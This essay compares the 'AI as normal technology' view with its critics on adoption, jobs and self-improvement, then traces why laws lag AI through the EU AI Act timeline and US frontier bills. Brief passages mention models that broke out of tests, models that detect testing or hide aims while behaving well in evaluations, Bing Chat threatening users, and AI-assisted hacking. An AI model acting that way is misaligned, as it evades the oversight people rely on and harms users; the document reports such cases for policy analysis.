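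Forecasters who overrated nuclear power and self-driving cars relied on one favourable part of a larger problem, such as cheap fuel or ordinary driving. A forecast that extends a benchmark score to a whole occupation can go wrong in the same way. Unlike those technologies at the time of the forecasts, AI already has paying customers on a large scale. Strauss spoke three years before the first large nuclear power station opened in the United States, and Musk had no robotaxis in service when he made his forecast. But much of the AI companies' revenue comes from work that people can check before they use it. The experience with cars suggests more caution about forecasts that need AI to work unsupervised where mistakes are serious, because a system that succeeds nearly every time may still need constant supervision.

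## The case that slow adjustment is reasonable

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, no matter how quickly the models improve. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. If this argument is right, households and firms are planning well when they plan for gradual change, and much of what looks like normalcy overhang is accurate forecasting.

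Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is important and that its effects are hard to foresee. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, described it as transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they pointed out that the harm chatbots did to some users' mental health had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people expected had not happened.

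Their argument has four premises:

1. Inventing an AI method, building products with it, getting people to use them and reorganising work around them are separate stages, and each moves at its own speed.
2. Safety, the habits of organisations and the time people need to learn all slow the later stages.
3. AI affects society when people use it, so its effects follow adoption, not benchmark scores.
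4. Many of these limits lie outside the AI, so a better model can't remove them, even one that improves itself.

They conclude that society will change gradually, which would make people who expect gradual change largely right.

### From a model to everyday use

In slides for a World Bank conference, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. Researchers invent language models, a company builds a code editor that uses one, and individuals start making simple apps with it. Later, people may come to expect software tailored to each of them.

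A benchmark measures only what the model can do. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to test because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that work is hard to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

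Company demonstrations can mislead in the same way. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

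One forecaster's record also suggests that predicting AI's abilities is different from predicting its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, described how AI might develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but report that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that general-purpose AI can skip some of the usual stages. A hospital that buys a system for predicting one illness has to hold meetings, hire specialists and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can just ask a chatbot. The group cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose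 from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to AI, or having tried it, is different from relying on it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. That is far below the other survey's 76%, but the two surveys asked about different uses, and neither measured how much the doctors relied on the answers.

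The best figures for this case are about working time. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive. If people use AI in 2% of working hours and get 25% more done in them, productivity across the economy rises by 0.5%. If a better model let people get twice as much done in those hours as they would without AI, but nobody used it for longer, the rise would still be only 2%.

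Hours of use are becoming a worse measure as agents improve. A person who gives an agent a task and leaves for four hours has used AI for only a few minutes, however much the agent gets done. The AI Futures Project adds that brief uses can be important. For example, some people suspected that a chatbot had supplied the formula for President Trump's April 2025 tariffs, though the government denied it. Getting the formula that way would have taken a single session.

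Stages seem to move at different speeds, but the gaps between them vary by task. Vinsel (2026) finds in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", but the Anthropic programmers Clark described changed how they worked within a few months.

### Careful and careless adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety slows adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether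 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first.

The AI Futures Project objects that hospitals are among the most cautious organisations, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted graphic abuse for hours after an untested update. Millions of people kept asking the chatbot factual questions. The group also thinks most of AI's importance will come from its use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI every day or several times a week.

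But bold adopters don't always win. In self-driving cars, Waymo was known for caution and became the leader. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes. They concede that safety was not rewarded in the same way in social media, where it is much harder to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Bold adopters are therefore most likely to succeed where their failures are hard to see or other people bear the consequences.

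The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades, partly because companies could put them on public roads only gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so future AI might also need much less practice. Even if training were shorter, the cars would still need long test drives to prove they are safe.

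### AI that does the work itself

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to follow adoption because they picture existing organisations slowly learning to use it. A new company could avoid much of that delay by building its work around AI from the start, as new factories could install electric motors before the owners of steam-driven ones found it worth switching. Older competitors could then lose customers even if they had not adopted AI themselves.

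Clark predicted in May 2026 that autonomous companies earning tens of millions of dollars would exist by November 2027. He described an experiment in which one person at Anthropic directed nine AI agents doing AI safety research, and wrote that Anthropic felt more like a company of 40,000 people than 4,000. He could not see how the world would stay normal if such changes spread.

Even a company of this kind would need customers and, in many industries, a licence and someone to take legal responsibility. It would also need AI that works reliably without supervision. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's view that AI still couldn't do the whole of any job that existed in 2022, not even a translator's.

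Clark's account of Anthropic also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling how it does them. Clark found his colleagues moving into that role, as a "verification layer" above the agents. But he added that people often slowed the agents down, and that one of the company's largest tasks was learning to get out of their way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to resist giving agents that freedom, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes.

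### AI that improves AI

The AI Futures Project says its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about self-improvement. It expects that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop in which each model helps build a better one, until AI can overcome most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Thompson reports that Clark gives this a 60% chance of happening by 2028.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to a self-improvement loop. They expected AI's part in research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but thinks the growth could still be extremely fast.

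The best evidence so far is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of this speed-up to AI, which implies that Anthropic's models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But its estimate of the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

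METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings make "nowhere close" hard to defend, although a doubling is still far from a runaway loop. A runaway loop would require each improvement to bring about the next one sooner, despite limited computing power and the time experiments take.

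Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some processes would stay slow even if the loop begins. A drug trial that follows patients for a year takes a year, however capable its designer, and courts do not have to work faster just because lawyers do. The AI Futures Project replies that superintelligent AI could help persuade officials to cut red tape. Both points have some force, because AI might shorten a year's wait for a permit but not a year of observing patients.

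They have become more cautious about this part of the argument. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that their view would hold even if AI improved itself, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still didn't think any achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

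### What the dispute turns on

Thompson thinks many arguments about AI policy are really about whether AI is a normal technology. He finds the "normal" view persuasive on jobs. But he also asks what would happen if AI started to build better AI, since cars changed the world but could not turn themselves into something more powerful.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Dan Williams, who writes about AI and public debate, separates the direction of change from its speed and scale. He is sceptical of the belief that AI will soon automate AI research, become far more capable than any human and transform the world soon afterwards, partly because changes that large are very rare. But he finds no argument that rules them out, and he thinks the best objections show at most that such changes will be slower, smaller or more uneven. Even then, AI would take over more research,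 surpass people at more tasks and change more of the economy.

Both sides therefore disagree with someone who expects the future to look like the past. A 25-year-old who chooses a career assuming that AI will barely affect it has an overhang even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because they expect AI to transform jobs over a period of decades that is shorter than a working life.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the main disagreement is about AI's effects, not its abilities. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect the American economy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

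The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the economy to grow by 2.5% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* notes that this is above the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, but such growth is well within ordinary experience. After five years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year would be only about 2.5% larger than one growing at 2.0%.

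The researchers also asked about a scenario of rapid AI progress. Forecasters expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in that scenario, with AI causing about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. The researchers found that the experts' disagreement came more from their views about the economic effects of highly capable AI than from their views about how fast AI would progress.

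This finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what AI can do and what it changes. It also means that much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone were up to date on AI's abilities. But these are forecasts, and no economist has watched an economy absorb AI that outperforms people at most mental work. A press article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reported that most economists still saw little disruption to jobs but had begun to take the possibility seriously, and worried that policymakers were not ready.

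### Jobs and revenue so far

American employment looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and employment fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The bank also estimated that employment in data-centre construction was 319,000 jobs above trend.

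The layoff count is rough because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or replace workers with AI without saying so. The count also leaves out people firms never hired, which matters when hiring has stalled. The unemployment rate excludes anyone who has stopped looking for work. So AI may already have hurt some groups, such as graphic designers or new graduates, without much effect on the national figures.

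Call centres are a good place to look for early effects of AI, because chatbots can do much of the work. They have lost jobs, but gradually so far. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

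Revenue has grown much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's revenue from Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026. Revenue is better evidence of fast adoption than the number of people who have tried a chatbot, because it reflects only what customers pay for.

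The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning by July 2026 is still small compared with the American economy, at about 0.3% of a GDP of roughly $30 trillion. If that revenue grew 4.7-fold a year for two more years, it would reach $2.2 trillion, or about 7% of current GDP. By mid-2028, either revenue growth will have slowed a great deal or AI will have become one of the largest industries in the world. Continued growth at that pace would be hard to reconcile with adoption that takes decades.

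The table compares what has happened with what each side expected.

| Development | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project and Clark |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities grew quickly | Their argument allows for this but does not depend on it | Expected it |
| AI sped up research at Anthropic | Expected a gradual increase and thought self-improvement was far off | Expected it |
| Unemployment stayed low | Expected it | Expected AI companies, government and the military to change first |
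| AI revenue grew several-fold a year | Expected slow adoption, especially where mistakes are costly | Expected use and spending to rise quickly |
| Attackers made use of AI | Recognised that attackers can act without waiting for organisations to adopt AI | Clark warned that AI gives individuals the security skills of a state |

Low unemployment does little to settle the dispute, because both sides can explain it. Suppose the chance of unemployment this low in late 2026 was 95% if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and 80% if their critics are. Someone who started with even odds would now give Narayanan and Kapoor a 54% chance of being right. The speed-up in AI research is stronger evidence, and it favours the critics. If employment fell steeply soon after AI companies automated most of their own research, that would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor. Several years of automated research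 with little change elsewhere would strongly support their view.

### Harms that arrive before adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument about jobs does not apply to every danger. In their May 2026 reply to Thompson, they wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. One person with a capable model may be enough. They base their confidence about misuse on the separate claim that society can build defences at least as effective as the attacks.

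Unlike job losses, biased hiring decisions and doctors' over-reliance on AI, cyberattacks don't depend on many organisations using AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com reports in *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose at least eightfold, though AI probably wasn't involved in all of the breaches.

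The British agency found that attackers were using familiar methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. It thought good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary defences can work. But the organisations that most need better security have to find the money, replace old software and train their staff. Attackers can use a new model the day they get it, while defenders face the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor say slow every other use of AI. Slower adaptation may keep many jobs safer for now, but it will also give attackers the advantage for longer.

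Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI that misunderstood its instructions would fail in minor roles long before anyone gave it an important one. A robot that ran red lights or stole when sent to buy paperclips, for example, would be shut down and redesigned. This is a good reason not to expect a hospital to hand its decisions to an untested system. Early failures in minor roles offer less protection against harms that can occur before a model's release, because staff at AI companies run new models before outsiders have tried them. The models that broke out of tests in 2026 did harm without anyone having to adopt them.

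### How much of the gap remains

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that much of the apparent overhang in plans about jobs and economic growth over the next few years isn't real. Most firms that still expect to need their accountants and nurses in 2028 are probably right, even if their managers haven't followed AI progress. Comparing AI's latest benchmark scores with how little most workplaces have changed therefore exaggerates the overhang. Programmers and AI researchers are an exception, since their work is already changing quickly.

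People can also lose out by acting too soon. Narayanan warned young researchers about spending the next few years making money because they expect AI to replace them. If AI makes skilled people more productive instead, he argued, they will have missed an exceptionally good time to build skills. But someone who spends those years building skills that AI does replace could lose just as much.

The argument applies much less to longer plans, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to transform work over the coming decades. It also gives little reassurance about security. A hospital that keeps its present number of doctors for the next three years may have no overhang in its staffing plan, but it has a large one in its computer security if its budget assumes attackers are only as capable as they were in 2024.

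## Why laws and regulators fall behind

A hospital can correct an outdated security budget at its next budget round. Changing a law usually takes longer, because hundreds of politicians have to agree on the wording and an agency then has to implement it. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which scholars call the pacing problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that optimists and pessimists in the LEAP panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

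Passing laws sooner would not be enough, because lawmakers who act early know less. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time smog and traffic jams were the bigger problems, millions of people had homes and jobs they could reach only by car.

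### Where the time goes

Before a new rule has any effect, officials have to notice a change, gather evidence about it, draft the rule, pass it and apply it. These stages often overlap, and each has its own causes of delay.

Officials follow many subjects at once, so they often notice a gradual change only when something striking happens. AI's best score in hacking contests more than doubled during 2025, and the scores were public. But *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. According to Bullock, their attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities.

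Gathering evidence is especially hard with AI. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI's abilities improve quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version of this passage, which adds that a sudden leap in ability could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

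The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applies the dilemma to the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. If progress is extremely rapid and AI systems behave well in tests while hiding other aims, waiting until the danger is clear might leave too little time to solve the technical problems and train regulators.

Regulators can't get some of the missing evidence by waiting. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Companies also keep much of what they know to themselves. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

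A good safety record can mislead regulators too. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart during launch in 1986. If each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time (0.9^9), so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

US lawmakers have recently drafted AI legislation quickly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced its main provisions on advanced AI as a bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the seven weeks between the draft and the bill fast for Congress on any subject.

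Passing the bills has been much slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also describes many AI bills but little progress towards enacting them. Each bill has to compete for time on the floor, pass both chambers and get the president's signature. After that, an agency may need to hire specialists and write technical standards before companies can follow the new rules. This last stage has delayed the European Union (EU) most.

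### The EU AI Act, from 2021 to 2028

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, noticed AI early. It published a discussion paper on regulating AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Most dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Event | Date | Months since proposal |
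|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 19 |
| Parliament and member governments agree on the text | December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| Bans on certain uses of AI apply | February 2025 | 46 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 52 |
| Most other rules apply and enforcement starts | August 2026 | 64 |
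| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 80 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 88 |

The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. It classed a system for ranking job applicants as high-risk, for example, but not a spam filter. This worked badly for language models, which have no single intended use. Member governments had begun discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021, but the subject became urgent after ChatGPT came out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU "scrambled" to change the Act. The final version has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

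About 40 months passed between the proposal and the Act's entry into force. METR's time horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow to about 50 times its original length in 40 months.

That figure exaggerates how outdated the Act was in August 2024. Lawmakers kept revising the text until December 2023, and over the next eight months the same quantity would only slightly more than double. Many of the rules also don't depend on how capable AI is. The Act bans "social scoring", in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score. It also requires that people be told when they are talking to a machine. The reasons for both rules are much the same whether AI can handle ten-minute tasks or ten-hour ones.

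A rule goes out of date much faster if it contains a technical number. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Very few models had passed that threshold when negotiators chose it, and many more have since.

The rules for high-risk systems were in the original proposal but will be the last to apply. Companies need technical standards that explain how to comply with these rules. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

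On 29 May 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. The Commission had proposed it only six months earlier, so the EU can legislate quickly when a deadline is near and the change relieves companies of a burden. The Omnibus also added bans that have applied since 2 December 2026. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, they cover sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child abuse.

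Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus left them largely in place. Someone who supports the requirements could also object to the delay, since applicants ranked by AI will have to wait until December 2027 for the protection they were due to get under the Act by August 2026.

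The rules for general-purpose models applied less than three years after ChatGPT came out, while the rules for high-risk uses will apply more than six and a half years after they were proposed. One reason for the difference is that the Commission did not wait for standards on general-purpose models. By October 2026 it had not requested any, and it points companies to a code of practice instead. The code is quicker to produce but gives companies less legal certainty, because only companies that follow a formal standard are presumed to comply with the Act.

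### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models) that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

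| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |

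The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the company's research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December.

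Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, these measures would start in July 2028. Over 18 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 6-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately after the signing.

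A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and a company can't comply with standards that don't exist, as the EU found. The delay therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the sponsors expect AI to stand still. Jacobs describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The rules could then be up to date when they take effect, although the public would have less protection until then.

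The congressional calendar is a more immediate obstacle. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, but committees will have to consider them again.

The executive branch has moved faster by using powers it already had. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the LEAP survey, which had closed two days earlier, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The June order was not such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it was close to what panellists had thought was probably years away. More recently, a White House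 group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. One reason to want a law is that a president can drop such measures as quickly as he adopts them.

California, New York and Illinois have also acted before Congress, passing frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, argues that regulation should start with required transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. A company's duty to publish and follow its safety plan can stay the same while the plan changes with each model. The weakness is that the company largely decides what goes into the plan.

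### Whether lawmakers are unaware or disagree

Laws can lag because lawmakers don't know what AI can do, or because they know but disagree about how to respond. Briefings and demonstrations can inform lawmakers but will do little to resolve disagreements about policy.

The best survey evidence comes from local officials in the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after most people had heard of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Just over half (52%) of officials felt inadequately informed about AI. Democrats and Republicans differed more about policy than about AI's likely effects.

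Lack of knowledge and disagreement both seem to matter, but lack of knowledge did not stop most officials from wanting regulation. The surveys are three years old and covered local officials, who don't write federal law. The researchers knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions, which also surveyed local officials. It asked 690 of them mainly about uses of AI such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery.

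Evidence about Congress is less systematic. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff, who is behind the MONITOR Act, wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts and companies and was not sure that everyone in Congress had done the same. He was arguing for his own proposals, but he was in a good position to know.

The dispute over the Great American AI Act, by contrast, was mainly about policy. Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* explains that for three years the draft would have overridden state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but not general laws or state rules on how people use AI. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework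 yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. None of these objections depends on thinking that AI is weak or slow to improve.

Some politicians disagree about the facts. President Trump, whose veto of any of the three proposals would take two-thirds of each chamber to override, has called fears of human extinction a hoax. But his administration restricted two models in June, so a politician who rejects the most extreme warning may still act on a narrower one, such as the danger of hacking.

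Ignorance probably delayed the American government more before April 2026 than it has since. After the public alarm of September, members of Congress would have struggled to avoid hearing about AI. The three proposals also have much in common, which suggests that their sponsors agree on the problem and much of the solution. A survey could test whether ignorance still causes much delay by asking members of Congress to estimate AI's current abilities and next year's, then asking which policies they support. If better-informed members supported much the same policies as others in their party, more briefings would probably not speed up legislation.

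### The case for waiting

Lawmakers sometimes have good reasons to be slow. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal for the AI Act within a year, the law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared. Parliament could have amended it, but companies and national regulators would already have started preparing for the original version. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that supported the FRONTIER Act. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he warned against writing rules and "freezing them in place". He wants the government to rely on competing private verifiers and hold them responsible for results.

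Whether to pass a rule before a danger is confirmed depends partly on how hard the rule would be to repeal. Suppose a rule costs companies $1 billion a year, there is a 10% chance that the danger it addresses is real, and two years of research will settle the question. If legislators would repeal an unnecessary rule after two years, acting now costs $2 billion more than waiting. The rule is worth passing now if it would prevent more than $20 billion of harm in those two years if the danger is real. But if an unnecessary rule would survive for 20 years, there is a 90% chance of wasting another $18 billion. The expected cost of acting now rises to $18.2 billion, and the rule would have to prevent more than $182 billion of harm.

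Collingridge advised policymakers to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. One way to do this is to include a sunset clause, which makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the transparency and audit requirements in the Great American AI Act would have expired after three years. But a divided Congress could let a useful rule lapse just when AI has become more dangerous.

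Early rules can also protect established companies. A $5 million annual audit is trivial for a company with $65 billion in revenue, but it would take half the revenue of a company with only $10 million. The Great American AI Act would have applied its audits only to large developers, which avoids part of this problem. Licensing is harder to make neutral, because a company that already has a licence benefits when a rival can't get one. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, though a company can favour a rule for both selfish and honest reasons.

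Established companies may also prefer a weak law to a strong one. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could have prevented stronger regulation later. If he is right, people who want strict rules also have reason to fear acting too early, because Congress may not return to a subject it thinks it has dealt with.

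Lawmakers who act on predictions may regulate the wrong thing. A law written in 2023 against the harms most people then expected might have focused on election manipulation and missed chatbots' effects on some users' mental health. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants no new rules until researchers know what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors take a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

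Casper and colleagues answer that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence, and delayed regulation for decades by doing so. They add that five of the 17 co-authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, which the article did not disclose. Neither point shows that the argument for waiting is wrong, since honest people can make it too. Their stronger reply is that some rules produce the evidence others are waiting for. If companies have to report incidents and document how they test their models, regulators will learn sooner whether stricter rules are necessary. Bommasani and his co-authors also favour incident reporting, so the disagreement is partly about whether the law should require it.

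California eventually took this route. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He wrote that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several of the state's members of Congress had opposed the bill because there was little evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, which they published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A year after the veto, he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

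## Preparing before expectations catch up

Some protective measures take longer to put in place than any warning is likely to allow. If a hospital needs four years to replace its computer systems, and clear signs of an attack will appear only one year ahead, waiting for those signs means finishing three years late. To be ready in time, the hospital has to start while people still disagree about whether the danger is real.

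Suppose a measure costs 1, would prevent a loss of 20, and has a 10% chance of being needed. Acting now saves 2 on average, for a net gain of 1. But if a reliable warning were certain to arrive in time, waiting would be better. You would then act only in the 10% of cases where the measure was needed, and the average gain would be 0.1 × (20 − 1), or 1.9.

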